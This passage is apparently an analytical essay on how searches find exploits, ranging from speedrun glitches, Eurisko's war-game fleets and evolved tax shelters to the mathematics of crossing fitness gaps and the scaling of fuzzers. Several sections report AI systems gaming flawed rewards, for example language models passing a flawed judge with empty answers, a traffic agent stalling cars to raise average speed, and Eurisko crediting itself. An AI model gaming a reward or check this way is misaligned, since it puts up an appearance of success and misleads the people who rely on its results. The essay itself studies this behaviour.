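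Some players start out believing that a flaw must exist. In a July 2016 chat published by TASVideos, ais523 said he assumes any game allows arbitrary code execution unless it is very simple. Masterjun replied that he guessed the same, at least for games on the console that runs Super Mario World. In the project that followed, players worked for months to change one more value in memory so that the game would show its proper ending.

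Some glitches are still first found by chance. On March 13, 2025, a casual player known as Luigi's Sidekick posted a clip of a crash in the last level of The Lost Levels, the 1986 sequel to Super Mario Bros. About two weeks later, speedrunners noticed the clip and realized the crash might let them run their own code. Within days they had reproduced it, and the player threecreepio had built a tool-assisted warp to the ending, as GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip* recounts. According to the speedrunner Kosmic, a certain arrangement of objects makes the game load a long bar of fire into memory outside its proper list. Doing this twice starts a chain reaction that normally crashes the game, but a precise enough player can use it to win.

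Luigi's Sidekick had no idea how the crash had happened. Aimless play could trigger it, and thousands of people may have done so in the previous 39 years. But a crash alone doesn't help a player, and only someone with expert knowledge of the program could see its use and exploit it. The same may be true of the first credits warp, since Masterjun's account doesn't explain how anta came across it.

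The Lost Levels is based on the code of Super Mario Bros., so after the discovery Kosmic gathered a team to search the original game for a similar flaw, according to Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026). They found one in April 2026, some 40 years after the game's release. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* reports that it works only in the version for the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese add-on that loads games from disk into rewritable memory. Using the glitch is also slower than finishing the game normally, so a search that kept only faster runs would have discarded it.

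When Masterjun planned backward, he chose an instruction that would be enough, looked for an object that could supply its third number, and ignored everything else in the game. This also isn't global search, because he didn't compare all possible runs and pick the fastest. Planning backward let him find an exploit with no useful intermediate steps, but it depended on an accurate understanding of how the console works. When he and his colleagues lacked that understanding, as with the lucky instruction in the later version of the warp, they had to test what the machine did, and oddboo worked out the reason years later.

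## Loopholes in written rules found by people and by simple programs

Speedrunners often have to reverse-engineer a game's code before they can plan a glitch, but anyone can read the rules of a war game, a tax or a lottery. Finding out what those rules allow in combination may still take a lot of searching. Programs have found loopholes in written rules by trying thousands of designs, while people have found others after considering only a few options, because they understood what the rules rewarded.

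### Eurisko's war-game fleets

In July 1981, the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat won a national tournament of the war game Traveller with a fleet that his program Eurisko had helped design. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on spaceships. Most battles were tactically trivial, so the designs largely decided who won. Lenat (1983) writes in *EURISKO* that nobody connected with the program had played the game before the tournament.

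The rules for designing a fleet were more than a hundred pages long. A ship had about 50 features, such as its armor and engines, with roughly ten possible values each. This allowed about 10^50 different ships, and a fleet could include up to 100 ships.

Eurisko started from a fleet that Lenat supplied, which had 20 large, fairly fast ships with moderate armor and one huge gun each. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that about 20 such giants were the best choice, and most players brought something similar. The program then repeated these steps:

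1. It altered the fleet, for example by changing the number of ships, their size or their weapons, and discarded any design that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle against another fleet.
3. It listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed general rules that would favor the winner, such as "more armor is better."
4. It checked these rules against recorded battles. If several survived, it built fleets that followed one rule and violated another, and had them fight.
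5. It used the rules that held up to choose later alterations.

Eurisko altered its fleet designs at random at first, then more selectively. Like CMA-ES in the imitation of Doom, it was a local search that learned which changes to try, but it stored what it learned as readable rules. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko treated such a cycle like a local optimum and tried a very different design.

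*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts Eurisko's total at about 10,000 battles, far fewer trials than the Q*bert program needed. Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing, which would be about eight minutes per battle.

### The rules its fleets exploited

Eurisko's winning fleet had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armored, with many small missile weapons instead of one big gun. In a typical first exchange of fire, the fleet lost 15 ships and sank 5 of the enemy's 20. That left 81 ships against 15, and after four more exchanges the enemy had none left.

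Choosing many cheap ships over a few expensive ones might be sensible in a real navy, but other parts of the design relied on what Lenat calls unrealistic loopholes. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft of rule changes, helps to explain some of them.

- **Crew:** A hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.
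- **Damage:** Most of the ships carried a single laser just to absorb enemy fire. If a ship had several batteries of one weapon, each hit removed a whole battery, but the last battery only grew weaker in steps. A lone laser could therefore take more than one hit.
- **Missiles:** Housman complains that missiles weighed nothing and that launchers reloaded forever, which favored fleets that relied on them.
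- **Repairs:** One tiny, agile boat was practically impossible to hit. A losing player could leave it alone at the front, withdraw and repair all the other ships, and in effect start the battle again. Lenat pointed this out to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

Eurisko reached some of these features gradually, such as when its ships became less agile and more heavily armored over many battles. It found the boat by accident, when a lifeboat from an otherwise awful fleet survived round after round because nothing could hit it. One lucky appearance was enough for the search to keep it, as with the collision bug that threw Sims's creatures into the air. Eurisko then looked for a ship that could destroy such a boat and found an unarmored one with the largest possible guidance computer and a single, easily aimed weapon. That ship would have been nearly useless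 against normal ships.

Lenat's opponent in the final had evidently found part of the same strategy. The opponent's fleet also had heavy armor, low agility and few large guns, though it was less extreme and had neither of the special ships. Lenat doesn't say how the opponent arrived at this design.

### Lenat's share of the credit

Lenat typed in 146 concepts, each about half a page long, to describe the game and its rules. He also read the results after every 12 hours or so of computing, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. He says that the program came up with all the innovative designs, but that neither could have won alone. The case is therefore good evidence that a partly random search can find loopholes in a long rulebook, but weak evidence of how far the search would have got without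 his corrections.

The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and banned repairs. Eurisko's new ships were mostly very fast and had no armor, and Lenat won again. He told Johnson that the final rules had come out only a week or so before the tournament, and that general lessons from the first year had let the program adapt. One lesson was to choose nearly extreme values, such as 96 ships when the limit was 100. But Lenat's own files included Housman's draft, in a file dated February 1982, so he may have known about some of the changes for months. The organizers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he stayed away.

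Eurisko's own scoring also had a loophole. The program gave each of its rules a value, and Lenat noticed that one rule's value kept rising. As Johnson recounts, this rule did nothing useful. It looked for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

For decades, Lenat's account was hard to check because he kept the program's code private. After his death, enthusiasts found it in a Stanford archive. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* that another user has since run the program with almost no changes, so others may now be able to test what it does.

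### A tax shelter built from supplied parts

Evolutionary search has also found a loophole in tax law, though from a much smaller set of options. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) wanted to help authorities anticipate new tax shelters. In *Detecting tax evasion*, they tested their algorithm on a known shelter called iBOB.

The owner of a property normally pays tax on the difference between its sale price and its basis, which is roughly what the owner paid for it. In the study's example, Mr. Jones controls a chain of partnerships, and one of them, NewCo, owns a hotel worth $200. His share of the value is $198 and his share of the basis is $119, so a sale would give him a taxable gain of $79. The shelter removes this gain in two steps:

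1. A family trust that Jones also controls buys the stake in NewCo. It pays with a promissory note for $198 that it never intends to honor, and the note is taxable only when someone makes a payment on it. Because of the purchase, the tax rules allow the trust's share of the basis to rise to $198.
2. NewCo sells the hotel to an outsider for $200. Jones's share of the price is $198 and the basis is now $198, so the taxable gain is zero.

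Each transaction looks legal by itself. Authorities can still disallow the combination because it has no business purpose except to avoid tax.

The algorithm stored each scheme as a list of whole numbers. It used a grammar, which listed the options for each part of a transaction, to translate the numbers into transactions. To choose among five parties, for example, the program divided the next number by 5 and used the remainder. The number 11 leaves a remainder of 1, which stood for NewCo. A mutation that changed one number could replace a party, an asset or a price, and sometimes also changed how the program read the rest of the list.

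A second population consisted of audit score sheets. Each sheet divided a total weight of 1 among suspicious events, such as the exchange of the hotel for a promissory note. A scheme's audit score, s, was the sum of the weights for the events it contained, and stood for the likelihood of an audit. Selection among schemes favored high values of

d × (1 − s)

where d is the tax loss that the scheme produced. Selection among score sheets favored low values of the same quantity. As in hide-and-seek, each side's best move depended on what the other side was doing.

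Each run kept 100 schemes per generation for 100 generations, or about 10,000 schemes in all. When the score sheets could not recognize iBOB, the search found it in 34 of 100 runs. In those runs, the schemes first used more obvious tricks, and iBOB took over after the score sheets had adapted to detect them. When the sheets could recognize every way of saving tax, no scheme did well. In a third experiment, each sheet ignored one type of event. The schemes and score sheets then kept adapting to each other, but new schemes spread quickly and the score sheets took longer to catch up.

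The search put the shelter together by itself, but from parts that the researchers supplied. Their grammar had five parties and ten assets, namely the hotel, three amounts of cash, three promissory notes and stakes in three partnerships. A transaction needs two parties and two assets, which gives

5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500

possible transactions, many of which make no sense. The family trust, the note and the hotel were all on the list. If a program made every choice at random, a pair of transactions would match the shelter about once in a million times, so 10,000 random pairs would include it about 1% of the time. The actual rate of 34% suggests that selection helped a great deal. The comparison is rough, though, because a list could hold more than two transactions and so had more chances to contain the right pair.

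Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that they limited the grammar because the search could not find good schemes without help. They also tried a longer chain of partnerships, with 500 schemes per generation, and the search found a version of the shelter in all 100 runs. It never produced a similar purchase further up the chain, where it would have saved no tax.

### Searching the text of real laws

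In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated real company and tax laws into logical rules. Their program planned how an American company with a valuable patent could set up subsidiaries in Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and Bermuda.

The program built each plan one action at a time, by creating a subsidiary, licensing the patent or transferring it. It chose which plans to extend at random, giving some weight to short plans and some to profitable ones. It extended about 1,000 plans in each of about 50 rounds. The weight on profit grew over time but reached only about a third by the end, so the program explored a wide range of plans instead of pursuing only the best one so far.

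The researchers then compared plans that earned the same revenue in the same countries. Such plans should leave the company with similar profits after tax, but the profits fell into groups with sharp steps between them. Plans in the most profitable group used two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times each, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 times in the other groups. Another program searched the profitable plans for a common structure and found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the other companies.

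This is the core of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich," which companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The program rediscovered this known scheme from a selection of laws that included the ones the scheme relies on. Finding an unknown loophole would require many more laws, and translating them is the main obstacle. Fratrič and colleagues tried using language models for the translation, but in early 2025 even the larger ones weren't reliable enough.

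### Agents that moved their income

Simple learners can also find a tax loophole without any description of the law. *The AI Economist* (2020) describes a simulated economy in which agents learned to earn income while another learning system set their taxes. Each game had ten tax periods, and the agents paid tax on their income from each one. When the tax schedule taxed the highest part of an income at a lower rate, the agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which reduced their average tax rate.

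Suppose an agent earns $200 over two periods. One schedule taxes the first $100 in each period at 40% and the rest at 10%. The other reverses the two rates.

| Income in the two periods | Total tax at 40%, then 10% | Total tax at 10%, then 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 and $100 | $80 | $20 |
| $150 and $50 | $65 | $35 |
| $200 and $0 | $50 | $50 |

Under the first schedule, moving x dollars from one period to the other changes the total tax to

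80 − 0.3x

so every dollar saves 30 cents. An agent can therefore learn the trick in small steps, with a reward for each. An agent that earns only $50 per period has no such path, because even if it moved all its income into one period, none of it would reach the lower rate. The example in the paper is the most skilled agent, which had more income to move.

Taxing each agent on its average income over the whole game would close the loophole, but the researchers left it open. *The AI Economist* (2021), a later account of the project, reports that the learned tax policy still balanced equality and productivity better than the alternatives.

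### A lottery that sometimes paid more than it cost

Players of the Massachusetts lottery game Cash WinFall found a profitable rule by doing arithmetic. A ticket cost $2, and players picked six numbers out of 46. If the jackpot reached $2 million and nobody won it, the lottery shared the money among players who had matched three, four or five numbers. The state's Inspector General, Gregory Sullivan, reported in 2012 that a few groups had been buying tickets in bulk for these drawings, known as roll-downs.

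In an ordinary drawing, matching five numbers paid $4,000, four paid $150 and three paid $5. Together, these prizes were worth

4,000/39,028 + 150/801 + 5/47 ≈ $0.40

per ticket, where each denominator gives the odds of winning that prize. The jackpot and a free ticket for matching two numbers added a little more, but the average player still lost money.

In a roll-down, players also shared the jackpot. If it contained J dollars and the lottery sold N tickets, the value of a ticket rose to about

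0.40 + J/N

With $2 million to share among a million tickets, a $2 ticket was worth about $2.40. Buying stopped being profitable once the lottery sold about 1.25 million tickets. If it sold a million, there was also about a 10% chance that somebody would win the jackpot and cancel the roll-down.

Only about one ticket in 45 matched three or more numbers, so a reliable profit required thousands of tickets. To find the opportunity, people needed to know the roll-down rule, some basic probability and roughly how many tickets others would buy. They didn't need to try out strategies, because the main choice was whether to buy for an ordinary drawing or a roll-down. Jerry Selbee, a retired shopkeeper, had already worked out the same flaw from the brochure for a similar game in Michigan.

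In August 2010, a group started by MIT students went further by buying about 700,000 tickets when the jackpot was still around $1.6 million. This pushed the jackpot over the limit and caused a roll-down that other players weren't expecting. Sullivan concluded that bulk buying didn't change anyone's odds of holding a winning ticket. By the formula above, however, each extra ticket reduced the other players' share of the money.

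### An own goal worth scoring

On January 27, 1994, Barbados had to beat Grenada by at least two goals to qualify for the Caribbean Cup, a soccer tournament. No match could end in a draw. If the score was level after 90 minutes, the teams played extra time, and the first goal won the match and counted as two.

Barbados led Grenada 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. A 2–1 win would have eliminated Barbados, so with about three minutes left its players deliberately scored an own goal to make it 2–2 and force extra time, where a goal counted as two.

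Suppose Barbados had a 10% chance of scoring again in the last three minutes and a 50% chance of winning in extra time. The own goal would then have made Barbados five times as likely to qualify. Grenada's players realized that a goal at either end would now send them through, since they would qualify even if they lost by one goal. Barbados had to defend both goals until the 90 minutes ended, and then won 4–2 in extra time.

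The players had only two options to compare, but they had to know how the tournament counted goals. A hill climber that evaluated each kick by the current score would have rejected the own goal, because it turned a lead into a draw.

### How children learn to use loopholes

A child who hears "put the tablet down" may lay it on the table and keep playing. In *Learning Loopholes* (2025), Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and colleagues report four studies of this kind of deliberate misunderstanding, with 723 participants in total. The first covered children aged 3 to 18 and found that the behavior appears at around age 5 or 6. In the second, children aged 4 to 10 expected a child who used a loophole to get into less trouble than one who simply disobeyed. In the other two, children aged 5 to 10 predicted that others would use loopholes more often when their wishes conflicted with their parents',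 and older children were better at inventing loopholes.

A child who misunderstands an instruction on purpose has to know what the parent means and notice another reading of the same words. An everyday instruction may have only two or three plausible readings, so the child has little to search through. Eurisko did not understand what Traveller's rules were for, and had to fight thousands of battles instead. Lenat thought this ignorance also helped, because most players designed fleets by analogy with real warfare, while the program had few preconceptions about what makes a good fleet.

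## What decides whether a local search reaches an exploit

The Barbados players found their loophole by comparing two options, while the hide-and-seek seekers needed about 380 million games to start riding boxes. The table compares the main cases. An exploit has a partial payoff if completing only part of it raises the score. A dash means the published account gives no figure.

| Exploit | Search method | Trials | Partial payoff | Runs that found it | Knowledge supplied |
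|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall creatures that fall over | Evolutionary algorithm | About 24,000 creatures | Yes | – | None |
| Circuit that relies on one chip | Evolutionary algorithm | About 250,000 tests | Yes | – | None |
| Blinking platforms in Q*bert | Evolution strategy | One million to several million games | Only up to the end of the level | 1 of 3 | None |
| Boat circling a lagoon | Reinforcement learning | – | Yes | – | None |
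| Box surfing | Policy gradient | 380 million games | Probably | – | None |
| Suppressing imagined fireballs | CMA-ES | About 12,800 controllers | Probably | – | Access to the simulator's memory |
| Sorting program that returns an empty list | Evolutionary algorithm | – | Perhaps not needed | – | None |
| Graphics programs that evade the timer | Policy gradient on a language model | – | Probably none | – (82 of 250 programs) | The model's training on code |
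| Empty answers to a flawed judge, seeded, hard problems | Policy gradient on a language model | 76,800 answers | Not needed | 12 of 21 | Examples of the exploits |
| The same, without seeding | Policy gradient on a language model | 76,800 answers | Not needed | 0 of 3 | The model's ordinary training |
| Eurisko's fleet | Local search that learned rules | About 10,000 battles | For most features | – | 146 concepts and regular corrections |
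| The iBOB tax shelter | Evolutionary algorithm | About 10,000 schemes | Unclear | 34 of 100 | All the parts of the shelter |
| Credits warp of 2013 | People varying a saved game | 45,875 reloads | None | – | Detailed knowledge of the console |

The number of trials explains little by itself. A trial could be a five-second test of a circuit or a game of almost half an hour. The search for the tax shelter succeeded about a third of the time with only 10,000 trials, but the researchers had supplied the parts. Few of the accounts give a success rate, so for most of these exploits it is unclear whether the search was likely to succeed or just lucky.

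### Common exploits and rare ones

Suppose a search tries N independent candidates, and each has a probability p of containing a certain exploit. The chance of finding it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try independently has a small probability p of containing an exploit, the chance of finding it reaches 50% after about 0.7/p tries and 95% after about 3/p. An exploit present in one candidate in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of finding it, and one present in one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

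A search can succeed by finding any one of a simulator's exploits, though. If a simulator has 1,000 unrelated flaws, and each turns up in one candidate out of a million, a search that tries 10,000 candidates has only a 1% chance of finding a given flaw but a 99.995% chance of finding at least one. Researchers who correctly expect the search to find an exploit may therefore still be surprised by which one it finds.

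A common solution can beat the one engineers have in mind. *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) describes an example in which eight small robots had to drive to a lamp. Each robot's controller received a single bit, showing whether the left light sensor was getting more light than the right, and used four weights to turn it into two motor speeds. Each weight was a whole number from −8 to 7, so there were only 16⁴, or 65,536, possible controllers. The more often a robot reached the lamp, the more often it broadcast its weights, and nearby robots copied them one weight at a time. Each copied weight was equally likely to stay the same, rise by 1 or fall by 1.

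The researchers' hand-designed controller swung left and right on its way to the lamp. In many runs, evolution instead produced robots that looped, always turning in the same direction, with the light changing only how tightly they turned. The evolved robots eventually reached the lamp more often than the hand-designed ones, even though looping looks inefficient. The difference fell just short of the usual 95% confidence level.

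Watson and colleagues suggested that looping controllers might make up more of the search space. Lehman and colleagues, who include Watson, later reported this as a finding. They say that looping fills an extremely large part of the space, while the swinging motion, which needs a delicate balance between slight turns in opposite directions, fills a tiny part. They don't give figures for either. Looping also had the advantage of working at high motor speeds, whereas the hand-designed robot had to drive more slowly because it could miss the lamp between two sensor readings. So the search probably found looping first, and selection also favored it.

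Looping was a legitimate solution, but selection acts only on the score, so the same reasoning applies to exploits such as the enormous braking forces in Feldt's aircraft simulator.

### Steps that pay and steps that don't

Many exploits require several correct choices. The search is fastest if each correct choice raises the score and the search keeps it, and slowest if the score rises only when all the choices are correct.

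Exploits can also fall between these extremes. If a chain has L choices with m options each, and the score rises after every b correct choices, the average number of tries is

(L/b) × m^b

For ten choices with ten options, this gives:

| The score rises after every | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 1 choice | 100 |
| 2 choices | 500 |
| 5 choices | 200,000 |
| 10 choices | 10 billion |

The longest stretch without a reward therefore matters much more than the total number of choices. If each choice has ten options, a search takes about 1,000 tries to get through 100 choices that are each rewarded, but a million to get through six that are rewarded only at the end. This helps explain how evolution could build Thompson's circuit over thousands of generations, while speedrunners had to plan the much shorter credits warp in advance.

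The calculation assumes that the search never undoes a correct choice. Real searches do, and mathematicians have worked out how much this slows the simplest evolutionary algorithm. That algorithm stores one string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy unless the copy scores worse.

If the score is the number of correct bits, the search has a steady slope to climb. Take n = 100, with i bits still wrong. A step corrects exactly one of them and leaves all the others alone with a probability of

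i × (1/100) × 0.99^99 ≈ i/270

The average wait is therefore about 270/i steps. Adding these waits from 50 wrong bits down to the last one gives about 1,200 steps. The total grows in proportion to n log n, so doubling the string's length only slightly more than doubles the time.

In 2002, Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener analyzed a score whose slope stops short of the goal. It rises with every correct bit until only k are wrong. Strings with fewer wrong bits than that score worse than all the rest, except for the perfect string, which scores best. To cross this gap, the search has to flip exactly the last k wrong bits in one step. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) gives the probability of this as

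(1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n − k)

The average wait is 1 divided by this probability, so the wait grows in proportion to n^k. If one string scores 1 and every other string scores 0, the search has no slope to follow, and the time grows in proportion to 2^n, the number of possible strings. The table gives the results for 100 bits.

| What the search has to do | Average number of steps |
|---|---|
| Climb a steady slope from 50 correct bits | About 1,200 |
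| Cross a gap of 1 bit | 270 |
| Cross a gap of 2 bits | 27,000 |
| Cross a gap of 3 bits | 2.7 million |
| Cross a gap of 5 bits | 2.6 × 10^10 |
| Find the only string that scores | On the order of 10^30 |

A one-bit gap is the last step of an ordinary slope. Each additional bit makes the wait about 100 times longer, so there is a sharp limit on the size of gap the search can cross. In four million steps, about the number of games in a long Q*bert run, this search would cross a three-bit gap 78% of the time, a four-bit gap 1.5% of the time and a five-bit gap 0.015% of the time.

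These figures don't apply directly to other searches. The Q*bert program varied 1.7 million weights, and a small change in them could alter hundreds of joystick moves at once. A gap that is wide when measured in moves may therefore be narrow when measured in weights, or the reverse. The sharp limit should still appear wherever several independent changes must happen together.

### A controlled test of stepping stones

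In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested the effect of partial payoffs directly. Their organisms were self-copying programs, like those in Ofria's other experiment, and could run faster by computing any of nine logic functions. The hardest function, EQU, compares two 32-bit numbers and marks every position where they agree. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could reproduce but couldn't compute any of the functions.

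In 50 populations, all nine functions earned energy rewards. The eight simpler ones multiplied an organism's energy by between 2 and 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward. The researchers also ran 360 populations in which one or two of the simpler functions earned no reward.

| Functions that paid | Average number of different programs tried | Populations that evolved EQU |
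|---|---|---|
| All nine | 12.2 million | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | – | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 21.5 million | 0 of 50 |

The populations without stepping stones failed even though they tried more programs. None of the 50 succeeded, so their true success rate could be as high as about 6%, but the difference from the 46% rate with stepping stones is far too large to be chance. No particular stepping stone was essential, since EQU evolved in at least one population whichever one or two functions the researchers left out. Lenski and colleagues concluded that any single path to EQU is extremely unlikely, but that there must be very many paths.

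They also traced how one population evolved the ability to compute EQU. The first organism that could do so had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for it, yet it differed from its parent by only one mutation. Of those 35 instructions, 22 also served simpler functions. Someone who saw only the finished program could easily think that the search had added all 35 instructions at once. People can make the same mistake about an exploit, so its complexity is weak evidence that the search reached it in one large step.

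The researchers wanted EQU, so it was not an exploit. But an exploit that needed as many instructions, and whose simpler versions earned no reward, should be just as hard for this kind of search to find.

In the population the researchers traced, 45 of the 111 steps to EQU improved an organism's fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. One mutation cut fitness by more than half, and the next one produced EQU. When they reversed the harmful mutation, the organism could no longer perform EQU. A hill climber that rejects every loss could not have taken this path, but a population can keep a few less fit organisms for a while.

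### Ways across a gap

A larger population doesn't always help. According to *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020), standard evolutionary algorithms need on the order of n^k trials to cross Droste, Jansen and Wegener's gap, whatever the population size. Discarding the parents in every round, as the Q*bert program did, lets the search accept a worse candidate, but it doesn't help here either. Strings inside the gap score lower than all others, so their descendants soon die out, whereas organisms that had lost half their fitness could survive a little longer.

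Climbing the slope adds little to the total search time. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) puts the average time at no more than the wait to cross the gap, plus smaller terms for climbing the slope and filling the population with good candidates. For a gap of five bits out of 100, the simplest search would spend about 1,200 steps climbing the slope and 26 billion trying to cross the gap.

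Larger mutations help somewhat. A search that always flipped exactly five bits would have about 75 million combinations to choose from, so it would need about that many tries on average instead of 26 billion. Researchers usually don't know the right size, so they sometimes use a heavy-tailed mutation, which mostly flips a few bits but occasionally many. *Runtime Analysis* notes that this speeds up the crossing by a factor that depends on k, but for any fixed gap the time still grows in proportion to n^k.

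Combining candidates can help more. If two strings have stopped at the edge of the gap with different bits wrong, each can supply some of the correct bits the other lacks. *Runtime Analysis* cites one analysis that gives a time on the order of n^(k−1) for an ordinary algorithm that combines candidates. With 100 bits, that reduces the time by a factor of roughly 100. But the strings have to differ, and the populations of both Sims and Thompson became nearly uniform.

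Another method, the compact genetic algorithm, stores the probability that each bit should be 1 instead of storing strings. It draws two strings at random from these probabilities, compares their scores, and shifts the probabilities slightly toward the better string. Because it draws whole strings, it can sometimes land on the far side of a gap. *A Tight Runtime Analysis for the cGA on Jump Functions* (2019) shows that it can cross small gaps in no extra time, but that for large gaps its time grows exponentially with the size of the gap.

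How hard a gap is to cross therefore depends on the method as well as the score. *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA* (2019) points out that the best possible method that learns only from scores needs on the order of n/log n trials even for a gap of nearly half the bits, the same order as for a plain slope. Such a method can be designed for this type of score, so it can compare the scores of well-chosen strings, deduce the target and go straight there instead of crossing the gap by chance, much like a player of the code-breaking game Mastermind. Masterjun likewise used his knowledge of the console's memory to plan the credits warp backward.

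A search can also keep candidates that don't look promising. Lehman and colleagues describe MAP-Elites, a program that searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk. For each combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground, it kept the fastest gait it found. The researchers assumed the robot couldn't walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. A search for speed alone would probably have discarded the first clumsy version of this gait.

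Kenneth Stanley had a similar experience with Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing which ones to vary. He was breeding a picture of an alien's face when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and he soon had a picture of a car. Someone trying to breed a car would probably have rejected the face. The experience inspired Stanley to develop novelty search, which selects candidates for being different from earlier ones instead of for a high score.

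### Keeping what the search has found

A hill climber needs to find an exploit only once, as long as the score is reliable. A language model trained by policy gradients must find it many times, because each reward makes the answer only slightly more probable. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a pattern earned at least 234 rewards before its frequency rose sharply. In a separate check, they built a judge that accepted any answer not written in the required box, and the model began to exploit this flaw after about 300 accepted answers.

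At its natural rate of empty answers, and assuming independent tries, the original model had a 99.98% chance of writing at least one in a run and so finding the exploit. But it could be expected to write only about eight, which was too few to learn it. Exposure, which counts expected rewards per step, is therefore more useful here than the chance of a first success.

A search can also lose an exploit through further random changes. Suppose the exploit depends on L parts, each copy damages any given part with probability u, and organisms with the exploit reproduce a times as fast as the rest. Their share of the population grows only if

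a × (1 − u)^L > 1

In Lenski and colleagues' experiment, the error rate u was 0.25% per instruction. With 35 essential instructions, about 92% of copies kept EQU intact (ignoring insertions and deletions), so even a modest advantage would have preserved it. At an error rate of 5%, only 17% of copies would keep EQU, and an organism with it would have to reproduce six times as fast as the others for EQU to persist.

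Selection therefore favors candidates that can withstand changes, sometimes at the expense of better solutions. In early experiments, evolved programs filled up with useless code. Lehman and colleagues explain that this made random changes less likely to hit the parts that mattered, so the offspring did better on average. But the useless code also slowed further improvement. An exploit that needs every detail exactly right is at a disadvantage in such a search, even after the search has found it.

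### When a larger network finds more

An agent's abilities can also determine whether it finds an exploit. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control and an Atari game. They varied network size, training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the accuracy of their observations. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true reward. In some cases, behavior changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold.

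In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joined a highway. The reward was the cars' average speed, but the true aim was short journeys. A larger network learned to hold its own cars still so the others could go faster. This raised the average speed but made the average journey much longer.

The training method was the same for small and large networks, so the exploit didn't require a different kind of search. A small network may have been unable to represent the behavior, or there may have been no series of small improvements leading to it. In Q*bert, too, a network could not reach the blinking platforms until it could complete the first level.

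Greater ability doesn't make every exploit more likely. A better agent may score so well by playing as intended that a weak exploit offers no improvement, as happened with the easy problems in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

### The cost of finding the next bug

Software testers have measured how the number of flaws a local search finds grows with the number of trials. They use fuzzers, programs that run other software on vast numbers of randomly varied inputs and watch for crashes. A gray-box fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches. It keeps inputs that reach new parts and varies them further, so reaching new code serves as a partial reward. Böhme, Cadar and Roychoudhury (2020), in *Fuzzing*, note that this feedback lets the fuzzer reach gradually deeper into the code.

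The size of the effect depends on how the program checks its input. Suppose a bug appears only if four bytes of the input match a particular value. If the program compares all four at once, a random value passes about once in 4.3 billion tries. If it compares them one byte at a time, and each match leads to new code, the fuzzer needs about

4 × 256 = 1,024

tries. The bug and the input that triggers it are the same in both cases. White-box fuzzers avoid the problem by analyzing the code and using a solver to work out which inputs lead down each path. They can calculate the required value directly, so they don't need a partial payoff, but they do need access to the program.

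In another 2020 paper titled *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk studied how well random testing scales. They used more than four years of processor time to test almost 300 open-source programs with two gray-box fuzzers. They found that finding the same bugs faster takes proportionally more machines, so finding them twice as fast takes twice as many. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, which hosted a talk on the subject, finding new bugs at a steady rate requires exponentially more machines. In notes on the paper, Reid (2020) repeats its comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one is harder.

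A simple model produces this pattern. If bug i appears in a share pᵢ of random inputs, the expected number of different bugs after N tries is the sum over all bugs of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N

Suppose there are ten bugs, where the first appears once in 10 tries, the second once in 100, and so on up to once in ten billion. After 1,000 tries, the search has probably found about three of them, and after 10,000 tries about four. Each new bug takes about ten times as many tries as the last. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the first three, but in a fixed amount of time it adds only about a third of a bug on average.

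If flaws in games and simulators are distributed in a similar way, any search should find the common ones quickly, and a large increase in trials should find only a few more. This holds only while the method stays the same. Feedback on code coverage or the ability to restart from a saved game changes the probability of finding each flaw, so a better method can help more than a thousandfold increase in machines. Fuzzers also look for crashes of any kind, while a game-playing search keeps only the flaws that raise its score. Even so, random variation can find serious flaws that people have missed. According to the same talk announcement, the speaker's fuzzers found more than 100 bugs in widely used software, including over 60 security vulnerabilities listed in the US national database.

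### Searches that nobody reports

Most of the older cases come from stories that researchers chose to tell. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Those 90 could have come from 900 searches if one in ten finds an exploit, or from 90,000 if one in a thousand does. The collection doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, and Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners as a next step.

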